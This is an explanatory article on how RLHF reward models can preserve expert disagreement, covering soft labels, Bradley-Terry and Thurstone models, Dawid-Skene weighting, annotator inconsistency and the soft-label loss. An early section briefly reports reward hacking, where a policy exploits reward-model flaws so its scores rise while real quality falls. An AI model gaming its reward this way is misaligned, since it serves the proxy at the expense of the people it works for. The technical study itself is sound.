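# Reward Models That Preserve Expert Disagreement: Soft Labels, Distributional Rewards and Policy Optimization

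## How several experts' judgments become one reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's opinions of its answers. Developers train a reward model on human judgments to score answers, then use its scores to train the language model. Experts often judge the same answer differently, and the distribution of their judgments on one item is called the spread. Most developers reduce those judgments to a single label before they train the reward model, so the label doesn't record how many experts dissented or how strongly. Researchers have proposed several ways to preserve the spread, but they disagree about which is best and whether the data developers usually collect contain enough information for any of them to work.

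### From judgments to a trained model

The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) divides the standard procedure into three stages. Developers first train a language model on good demonstrations, so that it answers questions instead of continuing a text. They then collect people's preferences between pairs of answers and fit a reward model to these preferences. Finally, the language model writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Researchers call the language model at this stage the policy, meaning a distribution over answers to a prompt.

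The algorithm also subtracts a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from a reference policy, usually the model that came out of the first stage. Without the penalty, the policy tends to exploit flaws in the reward model, and its scores keep rising while the quality people would see in its answers peaks and then falls. The RLHF Book, the online edition of Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, attributes this to the reward being at best a proxy for what people want.

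Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization (DPO), skip the separate reward model. DPO trains the policy directly on the preference labels, though it keeps the same formula for turning preferences into rewards. RLHF is also now only one part of the work developers do on a model after it has learned to predict text. Where a program can check an answer, as in much of mathematics, they now often use the result of that check as the reward. They still rely on human judgment when no program can check an answer's quality, as with a treatment question on which specialists disagree.

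### Ratings, comparisons and labels

Judges mainly give their opinions as ratings or comparisons. In a rating, a judge scores one answer, commonly from 1 to 5. In a comparison, the judge picks the better of two answers to the same prompt. According to Lambert, developers mostly train on comparisons and often keep ratings only as supplementary information. They can also turn ratings into comparisons by pairing the top-rated answer to a prompt with a randomly chosen lower-rated one. A comparison only shows which answer is better, so the preferred answer may still be wrong.

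Information is lost even with one judge. Many interfaces let the judge grade a comparison, for example from "A is much better" through "tie" to "B is much better". In its early work, Anthropic used an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so judges could not record a tie. Its researchers reduced the eight points to a binary label before training the reward model, which gave strong and faint preferences for the same response the same label.

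With several judges, developers must also choose how to combine the judgments. They can train on the majority label, which keeps only the most common judgment, or on the soft label, which is the share of judges who chose each option. Developers who work with ratings often average them instead.

Domain experts' judgments are reduced in the same way. *Med-RewardBench* (2025), a benchmark for testing reward models on medical questions with images, used three registered general practitioners with four to five years of clinical experience. They compared pairs of answers on six dimensions, such as accuracy and relevance, and a majority vote settled the uncertain cases. A majority label from three judges is the same whether they voted three to none or two to one.

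Averaging experts' scores also hides which measures they disagreed on. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support from language models, two clinically trained experts rated the same 60 items on several measures. Their agreement, measured by kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance alone would produce), was 0.80 on Soothe and 0.69 on Reframe, but only 0.40 on Endorse, with a confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.64. The researchers then compared two language models with the average of the experts' scores. On Endorse the models scored 0.63 and 0.65, well above the experts' agreement with each other. The researchers warn against concluding that the models judged better than the humans, because averaging removes the individual variation that made the experts disagree.

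These two studies are unusual in their choice of judges. Lambert reports that the preference data for the most popular models comes from professional workforces, typically hired through data vendors. Most research on disagreement also uses paid annotators, and its findings may not apply to physicians or lawyers, whose disagreements can have different causes.

### Ten specialists and two answers

An invented example shows how these summaries differ. Ten specialists rate two answers to a treatment question from 1 to 5. Answer A gets six 5s and four 1s, and answer B gets ten 3s. A might be a firm recommendation that six specialists endorse and four consider harmful, and B a cautious reply that all ten find acceptable but unimpressive.

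If each specialist prefers the answer they rated higher, six choose A and four choose B. The majority label is therefore A, and the soft label is 0.6 for A. The mean rating of A is (6 × 5 + 4 × 1) / 10 = 3.4. Six ratings are 1.6 above the mean and four are 2.4 below it, so the variance is 0.6 × 1.6² + 0.4 × 2.4² = 3.84.

| Summary | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | six 5s, four 1s | ten 3s |
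| Majority label | preferred | not preferred |
| Soft label | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Mean rating | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Variance of ratings | 3.84 | 0 |

Each summary discards something different. The majority label would be the same if all ten specialists had preferred A. The soft label shows that four specialists dissented but not how strongly. If six specialists had given A a 4 and the other four a 2, the share would still be 0.6, although the variance would fall to 0.96. No specialist gave A the mean score of 3.4, and six 3s and four 4s would produce the same mean. The variance shows how far apart the specialists are but not which side is larger, since four 5s and six 1s would also have a variance of 3.84. Only the full list of ratings shows that A divides the specialists into two groups with nobody in between.

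### The Bradley-Terry model

A reward model needs a rule that connects the scores it assigns to the preferences people express. Nearly all reward modelling starts from the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each answer a number, the reward, and makes the chance that a judge prefers answer A to answer B the logistic function of the difference between the two rewards:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

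Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5. A lead of 1 gives about 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives about 0.95. To reproduce the specialists' vote share of 0.6, A's reward must exceed B's by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

The mathematician Ernst Zermelo devised the Bradley-Terry model in the late 1920s to rate chess players, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry independently rediscovered it in 1952 (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023, *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*). Only the difference between rewards enters the formula, so adding ten to every reward changes no prediction. The model always implies one consistent ranking (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026, *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*), so it cannot represent a cycle in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A. Majorities can form such a cycle even when every judge is consistent, for instance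 when three judges rank the answers ABC, BCA and CAB.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes training a reward model under this rule as logistic regression on reward differences. The result is a proxy built from comparisons, and its raw score has no absolute meaning. There are also far fewer comparisons per item than in the Bradley-Terry model's original uses. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives the example of a public arena that ranked 130 chatbots using more than 1.7 million comparisons, so each chatbot took part in over 26,000 on average. In reward modelling, an answer typically appears in only one comparison. The reward model therefore learns which features of a text go with a higher reward, so that it can score answers that nobody has judged. But one comparison by one judge never shows a vote share. If a developer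 had asked just one of the ten specialists, the dataset would contain only "A" or only "B".

Sun and colleagues also explain what the formula assumes about judges who disagree. Each answer has one fixed true value. Every judge perceives that value with a personal bias added, and always picks the answer that seems better. If the difference between a judge's biases for the two answers has a standard logistic distribution across judges, the Bradley-Terry formula follows. The model therefore treats disagreement as noise around a single true value, with the same spread for every pair of answers, so a vote of six to four can mean only that A is slightly better than B. The formula gives the same 0.6 for two nearly identical bland answers as for the specialists' divisive case.

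### Thurstone's model

An older model allows more. Louis Thurstone, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, published it in 1927 to measure things such as the excellence of handwriting. In Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, the perceived worth of an item fluctuates, and its values form a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The centre of the curve is the item's place on the scale. Its standard deviation, which Thurstone called the discriminal dispersion, belongs to the item, and an ambiguous specimen has a larger one than a clear specimen. Writing μ for the centre and σ for the dispersion, and assuming that the two perceptions vary independently, the law becomes

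$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. Thurstone's full law has a further term for correlation between the two perceptions.

Bradley-Terry turns a gap in worth into a probability with the logistic curve, and Thurstone does it with the normal curve. When all items share one dispersion, the simplest of Thurstone's five cases, the fitted models are usually very similar, as Hamilton and colleagues note. They differ more when each item keeps its own dispersion, because Thurstone's formula can then give a close vote or an almost unanimous one for the same gap in average worth. With the specialists' means and variances, the gap of 0.4 divided by the square root of 3.84 gives a probability of 0.58, near the true share of 0.6.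 If the specialists had nearly agreed about A, with the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.2, the formula would give about 0.98.

The 0.58 is close partly by luck, because six 5s and four 1s look nothing like a bell curve. Thurstone designed his law for one observer who judges the same items many times. He thought it safe to extend the law to a group only if the group is not "split in some curious way" by prejudices about particular features of the specimen. Specialists from two schools of thought about a treatment are split in this way.

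### Spread and model uncertainty

A reward model can also be uncertain because its training data is limited. More data would reduce this model uncertainty, but it would not reduce the spread of expert judgments, only measure it more precisely. Thurstone's paper already makes this distinction, since it treats dispersion as a property of the specimen, whereas the standard error of an observed proportion shrinks as the number of judgments grows.

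In the specialists' vote, a share of 0.6 from ten independent judges has a standard error of about 0.15, so the true share in the wider profession could easily be 0.5 or 0.7. With a thousand judges, the standard error falls to about 0.015. If the share is still 0.6, the profession is as divided as before, and the developer is only more certain of the split. Sun and colleagues prove a similar result for reward models. Under smoothness assumptions, the error in a neural network's predicted preference probabilities goes to zero as the number of comparisons grows, but the predictions can still converge to a probability of 0.6.

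The right remedy for a reward model's uncertainty depends on its cause. If the model is uncertain because its training data has few questions about a rare disease, the developer should collect more judgments on that disease. If it is uncertain because specialists who have seen hundreds of such cases disagree, more judgments will show the same split, and the developer has to decide how the policy should handle the disagreement.

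### Four positions and three questions

Researchers and developers handle the six 5s and four 1s in four broad ways. The most common is to seek one agreed label, by vote or discussion, and treat the remaining disagreement as error. Others keep a scalar reward model, which outputs one number for each answer, but train it on the vote share, 0.6, instead of the label "A".

Others favor a distributional reward model, which outputs a probability distribution over scores for each answer. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proposed this in *Distributional Preference Learning* to deal with hidden context, meaning anything that affects a judgment but is not given to the reward model, such as who the judge was. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the Bradley-Terry model as a special case of such a probabilistic model. The remaining approach keeps several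 reward functions, perhaps one for each school of thought. It has a long-standing counterpart in statistics, the mixture of Bradley-Terry models, in which the predicted preference is a weighted average over several latent sets of rewards. Fang and colleagues call these mixtures "notoriously difficult to analyze".

The positions differ on three questions. The first is whether the data can reveal the spread. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) studies which reward a given set of comparisons produces, and Raheja and Pochhi cite a proof that comparisons of two answers cannot identify hidden types of annotator, whereas rankings of three or more may. The second is whether trained models learn the spread when the data contain it, or output a distribution that bears little relation to how experts divide. The third is whether the policy uses the spread. If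 the training algorithm receives only answer A's mean score of 3.4, the four specialists who gave it a 1 affect the policy only by lowering that mean, and the variance of 3.84 has no effect.

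## Training on one agreed label, and how much expert disagreement is error

Developers who train on a single label usually assume that each item has one true label and that judges disagree because some of them get it wrong. *Don't Waste a Single Annotation* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2023) states this assumption explicitly and contrasts it with the view that disagreement reflects judges' different beliefs. If the assumption holds, a reward model that learns to reproduce the disagreement learns the judges' mistakes.

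### The case for a single label

Many questions have a right answer. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which judges check whether a cited source supports a claim. One claim describes the Taylor series, a standard way to approximate a function, as a finite sum of terms, but cites a calculus textbook that defines it as an infinite sum. A judge who accepts this citation is wrong, and a vote share of 0.6 for accepting it would only be the fraction of judges who overlooked the word "finite".

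The judges in that test were six language models, not human experts. They were unanimous on 870 of 1,248 decisions, and a human reviewer settled the other 378. No model reliably matched the reviewer on these contested cases, and agreement with the reviewer about whether a source was relevant ranged from 38% to 85%. Most disputes about relevance involved a source on the right topic that contradicted the claim, which the written criterion did not clearly cover. Better instructions might have prevented many of them.

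Human judges make errors for similar reasons. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) lists lapses of attention, unclear guidelines and mistakes as causes of disagreement even on simple, objective tasks. Casabianca (2026), using terms from psychometrics, the science of measuring mental traits, writes that inconsistent raters add random error to scores, which makes the scores less reliable and hides real differences between the things scored.

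Taking a majority vote removes much of this error if the judges make mistakes independently. Suppose each judge is right 80% of the time on a question with two possible answers. The majority is right 90% of the time with three judges and 94% with five. A soft label would keep the errors that the vote removes. If four of ten specialists overlook a dangerous drug interaction, a developer has no reason to teach a reward model that the dangerous answer deserves 40% support.

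### The Dawid-Skene algorithm

Majority voting gives every judge the same weight. In 1979 Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to weight judges by their accuracy without knowing any of the right answers. They illustrated it with anaesthetists' grades of patients' fitness for a general anaesthetic.

Suppose several judges label each of many answers "safe" or "unsafe". The algorithm has four steps:

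1. Guess the true labels. The share of judges who chose a label serves as the first estimate of the probability that it is true. If two of three judges say "safe", that probability starts at 0.67.
2. Estimate each judge's error rates. Treating the guesses as correct, calculate how often each judge calls a safe answer unsafe and an unsafe answer safe. An answer with a 0.67 probability of being safe counts as two-thirds of a safe answer and one-third of an unsafe one. This step also estimates how common each label is.
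3. Re-estimate the true labels, giving more weight to judges with lower error rates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

In symbols, let $T_{ij}$ be the probability that item $i$ has true label $j$, and let $n^{(k)}_{il}$ be 1 if judge $k$ gave item $i$ the label $l$ and 0 otherwise. Step 2 estimates $\pi^{(k)}_{jl}$, the chance that judge $k$ reports $l$ when the truth is $j$, and $p_j$, the overall share of items with label $j$. Step 3 then applies Bayes' rule:

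$$\pi^{(k)}_{jl} = \frac{\sum_i T_{ij}\, n^{(k)}_{il}}{\sum_i \sum_{l'} T_{ij}\, n^{(k)}_{il'}}, \qquad T_{ij} \propto p_j \prod_k \prod_l \left(\pi^{(k)}_{jl}\right)^{n^{(k)}_{il}}$$

The result can go against the majority. Suppose the two labels are equally common, one judge is right 95% of the time and two others are each right 60% of the time. The accurate judge says "safe" and the other two say "unsafe". The weight for "safe" is 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.152, and the weight for "unsafe" is 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.018. The algorithm therefore gives "safe" a probability of 0.89.

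That 0.89 measures uncertainty about which label is true. It does not estimate the share of experts who would choose "safe", so it is not a soft label in that sense. The algorithm also assumes that judges err independently given the true label, and that a judge's error rates are the same for every item.

These assumptions matter when experts belong to two schools of thought. Suppose ten specialists label many answers about a treatment, and the same six always oppose the same four. On half of the answers the six say "safe" and the four say "unsafe", and on the other half the votes are reversed. The majority's label starts with a probability of 0.6 on every answer, so step 2 gives each of the six an accuracy of 0.6 and each of the four an accuracy of 0.4. Because 0.4 is worse than a coin toss, step 3 counts the four's votes as evidence for the opposite label. All ten votes now favor the majority,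 and each multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. The odds start even because the two labels are equally common, and the ten votes raise them to about 58 to 1. The probability of the majority's label therefore rises from 0.6 to 0.98 in one round, and the second round takes it almost to 1. Four specialists with a coherent rival view would cast the same votes as four who consistently make the same mistake, so the algorithm cannot distinguish them.

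The method also needs plenty of data. Wu and colleagues tested a variant of it on two sets of COVID-19 texts labelled by trained annotators. They scored classifiers by macro-F1, a measure of accuracy out of 100 that gives every category equal weight. On tweets about vaccines, the classifier trained on the variant's labels scored 71.7, and the one trained on majority labels scored 70.2. On debunked claims, which annotators had sorted into ten topics, the variant's classifier scored 19.6 and the majority-label classifier 67.1. Wu and colleagues attribute the variant's low score on the claims to the number of categories and the small sample. With ten categories, the algorithm must estimate 90 error rates for each annotator, and the dataset had only 1,480 claims, each labelled by one to six annotators.

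### Trusting, inverting and discarding judgments

Several newer methods apply the same idea to comparisons. *Who can we trust?* (2026) presents one for panels of language model judges. It estimates a ranking of the items and each judge's reliability together, using only the judges' comparisons.

Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, go further and let the learning algorithm invert an expert's preferences. Their method extends the Bradley-Terry model by giving expert $k$ a trust value $\alpha_k$:

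$$P_k(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_k (r_A - r_B)}}$$

With a trust value of 1, this is the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. At 0, the formula gives a probability of 0.5 whatever the rewards are, so the expert's choices have no effect on the reward. A negative value reverses the expert's preferences, so a choice of B counts as evidence for A. Training adjusts the rewards and the trust values together. An expert's trust value rises if their choices match the current rewards, moves toward zero if the choices are unrelated to the rewards, and becomes negative if the choices consistently oppose them. Experts don't need to judge the same pairs, so this model suits preference data better than Dawid-Skene does.

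The algorithm cannot learn from the data alone which experts to trust, because reversing both the rewards and the trust values leaves every predicted preference unchanged. A solution that trusts the wrong experts therefore fits equally well. To choose between the two solutions, Hosseini and colleagues assume that reliable experts outnumber adversarial ones. The rewards start at zero and the experts start with equal influence, so the larger group determines the direction of the learned rewards. In synthetic tests that met this condition, the method found the right direction about 99% of the time. It also beat three earlier methods on four simulated control tasks. The experts in these tests were designed to be reliable, noisy or adversarial, and none of the tests used a language model.

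Human specialists rarely fit these categories neatly. The method gives each specialist a single trust value. A specialist who shares the majority's view on most questions but rejects a particular treatment would keep a positive value, and the method would treat the rejection as an occasional error. A specialist from a rival school who opposed the majority throughout would get a negative value.

Some developers discard contested items. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that HelpSteer2, a dataset of human ratings that Nvidia published for training reward models, originally left out samples on which annotators disagreed strongly. This removes many slips, but it also removes any item that divides the profession. In the invented example, the reward model would train on answer B, which all ten specialists rated 3, but not on answer A, although it would still have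 to score answers like A when the policy wrote them.

### What annotators disagree about

Zhang and colleagues obtained the individual judgments behind HelpSteer2 and another dataset, MultiPref, to find out what the filtering and voting had hidden. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers. For each pair, four annotators chose the better answer or a tie, and marked each preference as slight or significant. The full HelpSteer2 data has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five annotators scored each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues treated a one-point gap between two scores as a slight preference and a larger gap as significant. The prompts in both datasets are mostly open-ended requests from real chatbot users, and neither dataset comes from a panel of specialists in one field.

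A pair counted as diverging if annotators disagreed about which answer was better, unless all their preferences were slight or ties. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs diverged, compared with 24% in HelpSteer2. Agreement between annotators was 0.27 in MultiPref and 0.39 in HelpSteer2, measured by a version of kappa that penalizes large differences more than small ones.

The percentages alone don't show that annotators held different preferences, because a pair counts as divergent if even one annotator disagrees. If four annotators preferred the same answer in every pair but each recorded the wrong choice 12% of the time, about 40% of pairs would still show a split. Such errors are less likely to explain the pairs in which annotators significantly preferred opposite answers. These pairs made up 11% of MultiPref and 15% of HelpSteer2.

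Zhang and colleagues examined 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and drew up ten categories of causes. Three of the researchers then independently coded 50 new pairs from each dataset. Because a pair could have several causes, they measured agreement in two ways. Kappa, which counted only identical sets of causes as a match, was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. Krippendorff's alpha, which gave partial credit for overlapping sets, was 0.68 and 0.62. The coders agreed far more often than they would by chance, but they still coded many pairs differently.

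| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Request open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal because of the model's limits | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
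| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that factors such as length, technical level and unclear requests influence more than 75% of disagreements, and that most disagreement comes from individual preference, not annotator error. The table supports a large role for preference. If one annotator wants a short reply about gold and silver necklaces and another wants a detailed one, neither has made a mistake.

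However, the 75% figure is better read as an upper limit. It includes disagreements that these factors influenced, but the same pair may also contain an error that one annotator missed. The error category covers mistakes in the answers, such as invented facts, and there is no category for an annotator who misread the question or clicked the wrong button. If one answer is long and the other short, a coder can attribute the disagreement to length even when the real cause was carelessness. Zhang and colleagues used existing judgments, so they could not ask the same annotators to judge the pairs again.

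The 39% figure also pools all four annotators of a pair, whatever their expertise, so it doesn't show whether experts in MultiPref disagree less often than ordinary annotators. Expertise could change why annotators disagree as well as how often. When physicians judge a treatment recommendation, length and format might matter less, and errors might matter more because physicians can spot them.

Work on other language tasks also suggests that disagreement is more than noise. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) cites Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's earlier finding on natural language inference, where annotators judging whether one sentence follows from another kept disagreeing as researchers collected more ratings. Careless mistakes at a steady rate would also leave a minority of wrong votes no matter how many ratings were collected, so persistent disagreement is strongest as evidence when the minority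 is too large for mistakes to explain.

### Ten materials researchers and an automatic score

*Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (Okabe, Kishida and colleagues, 2026) tested the error explanation on domain experts, using flat bands. Electrons in a crystal can have only certain energies, which physicists plot against momentum as curves called bands. A band is flat if its energy hardly changes with momentum, and materials with flat bands can have unusual magnetic or superconducting properties. A computer can score flatness by measuring how much a band's energy varies near the level that matters most for the material's behavior.

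Ten researchers trained in materials science or condensed-matter physics each judged the same 200 pairs of band structures. Among the pairs where the majority vote and the automatic score each favored one structure, the two matched 83% of the time. The mismatches in the other 17% could be expert error, if the score was right and individual experts sometimes misread the plots.

Independent errors would leave a recognizable pattern. If two experts depart from the score at rates $e_1$ and $e_2$, and their errors are independent, they should disagree with each other on a share of pairs equal to

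$$e_1(1 - e_2) + e_2(1 - e_1)$$

Two experts who each depart from the score on 20% of pairs, independently of each other, should disagree with each other on 32% of them. If they always depart from the score on the same pairs, they never disagree with each other. The ten researchers form 45 pairs of experts, and 44 of these disagreed less often than the formula for independent departures predicts.

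Okabe and colleagues point out that this count is weaker evidence than it looks, because some comparisons are hard for everyone, and experts may make mistakes on the same items without sharing a rival standard. The researchers therefore grouped comparisons by how clearly the score separated the two structures and repeated the test within each group. The prediction still exceeded the observed disagreement by 7.5 percentage points on average. They then simulated experts who found some comparisons difficult but shared no standard of their own. In these simulations, a difficult item could reduce experts to guessing, but it could not make them favor the structure that the score rejected. The average gap was 3.6 points, and none of 400 simulations reached 7.5. Between 4% and 9% of the simulations produced a count of 44 out of 45, so the researchers rely on the size of the gap rather than the count.

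The experts shared a standard that the score did not capture. In six comparisons, at least eight experts expressed a preference and at most a fifth of them agreed with the score. The simulations produced 0.48 such comparisons on average and never more than four.

This result is evidence against treating every departure from an automatic score as error, but it gives little reason to preserve disagreement among the experts, because they departed from the score together. In just over half of the comparisons, no two experts chose opposite structures, and pairs of experts gave the same answer 86.5% of the time on average. A majority label from these ten experts would capture most of what the score missed.

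Okabe and colleagues also estimated how many expert labels were mistaken. For this they used a separate training set of 3,504 votes, most of them the only vote on a comparison. They fitted a single reward to all the experts and assumed that a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels had been reversed at random. If the reward gives the recorded choice a probability of $p$, the chance of seeing that label becomes

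$$q = (1 - \varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1 - p)$$

The estimate of $\varepsilon$ was 5%, with an interval from 0.8% to 9.2%. In the same set, 21% of votes disagreed with the score, about four times the estimate. The researchers checked the method by reversing known fractions of labels in data with known right answers. The method gave 3.5% when the true figure was 5%, and 28% when it was 20%, so it is only a rough guide.

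The 5% is also an imperfect measure of carelessness. It may leave out an expert's mistakes on nearly identical structures, because the reward already gives either choice a probability near 0.5. It may also include the choices of an expert with a lasting minority view, because the model has only one reward for everyone and can treat those choices as reversed.

### Judges who disagree with themselves

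Asking the same judge twice is a more direct test, because a change of answer cannot come from a difference between people. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) compared the ratings that one person gave to very similar items on a 100-point scale, using two datasets of ratings by general annotators, PRISM and PluriHarms. They counted a difference of at least 15 points as inconsistent, and found that 20% of the repeats in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms were inconsistent.

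Some of the changes are hard to explain as considered opinion. One annotator gave the same exchange of greetings a 10, a 50 and a 100 on three occasions. Two requests for help disabling a nuclear reactor's safety systems differed only in wording, but another annotator rated one 100 for harmfulness and the other 0. Among requests that the researchers judged equivalent, 17% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

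Ghafouri and colleagues also examined 44 cases in which a PRISM annotator gave inconsistent ratings to the same exchange. They classified 57% of these as non-attitudes, meaning the person had no real preference and answered only because the task required it. In another 32%, the annotator seemed to have formed a preference on the spot. One person read a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model and rated it 87, then later 54, perhaps because it first seemed balanced and then evasive. These percentages don't apply to ratings in general.

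This inconsistency does not always cancel out in a vote. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators rated content 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Majority voting and Dawid-Skene both work best when errors are independent, which they are not when many annotators share a tendency. Shared error may also arise when a rater's own state, such as stress during distressing work, influences the labels (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026, *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*).

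The changed verdicts don't prove that the remaining annotators were right. Someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so part of the link between consistency and severity may come from the scale itself. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent annotators produces a better reward model. They also point out that consistency checks don't detect when annotators interpret the question differently. If one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, both may still be consistent.

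Experts change their minds too. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) had nine experts, three in language technology and six in the IT industry, score business proposals on qualities such as technical validity and innovativeness. About three months later, the experts scored some of the proposals again. Only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, while 37.5% rose by one point and 25% fell by one point. The paper does not give the number of repeated scores, but the percentages are consistent with as few as eight.

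Lin and colleagues still regard much of the disagreement between experts as legitimate, because a business proposal can be judged by several reasonable standards. They also found that the experts' standards were hard to write down. When they adjusted a language model to imitate each expert, adding the expert's stated criteria improved its accuracy for only one of the nine experts and lowered it for seven. The criteria may leave out knowledge that experts use but cannot explain, in which case a written guideline would lose some of the expertise behind their disagreement. Or the experts, who described their criteria after scoring, may have given reasons that did not guide their scores.

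### How much each side can claim

How much of the disagreement among general annotators is error depends heavily on how often they choose the wrong answer by mistake. In MultiPref, annotators split on 39% of pairs. If they mistakenly reversed 5% of their choices, the rate that Okabe and colleagues estimated for specialists on a much narrower task, four annotators who really agreed would still split on about 19% of pairs. About 25% of all MultiPref pairs would then be truly contested, and errors would explain roughly a third of the observed splits. At an error rate of 12%, errors could explain all of them. That is unlikely, because Zhang and colleagues found a plausible cause for most of the splits in the answers or the request, but their coding cannot establish the error rate. The strongest evidence of real disagreement is the 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs in which annotators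 strongly preferred opposite answers.

There is less evidence about domain experts, and it is mixed. The materials researchers mostly shared one standard, so a majority label would lose little. The nine experts who scored business proposals often changed their own scores, but never by more than one point. None of these studies compares how much a panel's experts disagree with each other to how much the same experts change their own judgments, and that comparison is needed to separate real disagreement from error directly.

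The repeated business scores allow a rough estimate of the noise in expert ratings. If each score is an expert's stable opinion plus independent noise, the noise variance is half the average squared change between two scorings. Here 62.5% of scores moved by one point, so the noise variance is about 0.31. That would be about 8% of the variance in the ten specialists' ratings of answer A, or about a third if they had given it six 4s and four 2s.

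## Training a single-number reward model on vote shares

Majority voting and the Dawid-Skene algorithm both estimate one true label from the votes. In *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) argue that when judges legitimately disagree, the distribution of votes is itself the correct target, not a noisy measurement of something else. Training a classifier on the majority label pushes its probabilities toward certainty even on items that divide people. On this view, the correct label for the ten specialists' comparison is 0.6 for A.

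The argument applies only to legitimate disagreement, because a soft label also preserves votes that judges cast by mistake. Small panels also give coarse targets. Three judges who each pick one answer can only produce a share of 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, regardless of how the whole profession would vote.

### The soft-label loss

A scalar reward model can learn from vote shares without any change to its design. Let $m = r_A - r_B$ be the margin between the two rewards, $p$ the Bradley-Terry probability that a judge prefers A, and $s$ the share of judges who chose A. Training minimizes the cross-entropy between the observed and predicted shares:

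$$L(m) = -s \ln p - (1-s)\ln(1-p), \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}$$

If $s$ is 1 or 0, this is the ordinary loss for a single label. When the margin changes, $\ln p$ changes at the rate $1-p$ and $\ln(1-p)$ at the rate $-p$, so the gradient is

$$\frac{dL}{dm} = -s(1-p) + (1-s)p = p - s$$

The gradient is the predicted share $p$ minus the observed share $s$, so it is zero only when the two are equal. The second derivative, $p(1-p)$, is always positive, so that point is the minimum. The best margin is therefore $\ln(s/(1-s))$, which is 0.405 for the specialists' vote, where $s = 0.6$.

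With the majority label, $s$ is 1 and the gradient is $p - 1$, which is negative at every finite margin, so training keeps raising A's lead. Even at a lead of 5, where the probability is 0.993, a larger lead would lower the loss. In practice, margins stay finite because developers stop training after a few passes and the same network has to score every other answer. But the loss does not keep the margin at 0.405, and Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models give one answer a decisively higher score in many contested pairs.

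Soft labels also reduce the influence of contested pairs. When the two answers have equal scores, $p$ is 0.5, so a six-to-four vote gives a gradient of −0.5 with a majority label and −0.1 with a soft label of 0.6. A unanimous vote gives −0.5 with either label, so with soft labels the gradient from the six-to-four vote is a fifth as large as the gradient from the unanimous one.

The cross-entropy is the sum of two parts. The entropy of the votes measures how divided they are, and no model can reduce it. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the prediction is from the votes and is zero when they match. For a 0.6 vote share, the entropy is 0.673, which is the lowest possible loss. A model that gives both answers the same score has a loss of 0.693, only 0.020 higher. A model that favors the majority answer by a margin of 3 has a loss of about 1.25. The soft label therefore penalizes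 overconfidence heavily but lowers the loss only slightly when a model finds a small lead.

Singh and colleagues also support this loss with the mistaken claim that the reverse KL divergence, which swaps the roles of the votes and the prediction, is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the most popular option. Forward and reverse KL are both lowest, at zero, only when the prediction equals the vote shares. For vote shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, putting all the probability on the first option gives a reverse divergence of 0.51.

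### Tests on classifiers

Singh and colleagues compared the two kinds of label on three classification datasets with non-specialist annotators. In ChaosNLI, 100 annotators per item judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In POPQUORN, about seven annotators per text judged how polite it was. For the third dataset, the researchers sampled 1,103 photographs with about 50 votes each from the larger CIFAR-10H collection, so that contested images were well represented. They used fixed pretrained networks to turn each text or image into numbers, trained only a small classifier on those numbers, and repeated each comparison with 10 random seeds.

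| Dataset | Accuracy, majority label | Accuracy, soft label | KL divergence, majority label | KL divergence, soft label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosNLI | 51.8% | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.319 |
| POPQUORN | 52.0% | 52.0% | 0.430 | 0.361 |
| CIFAR-10H-Hard | 78.5% | 78.1% | 0.596 | 0.406 |

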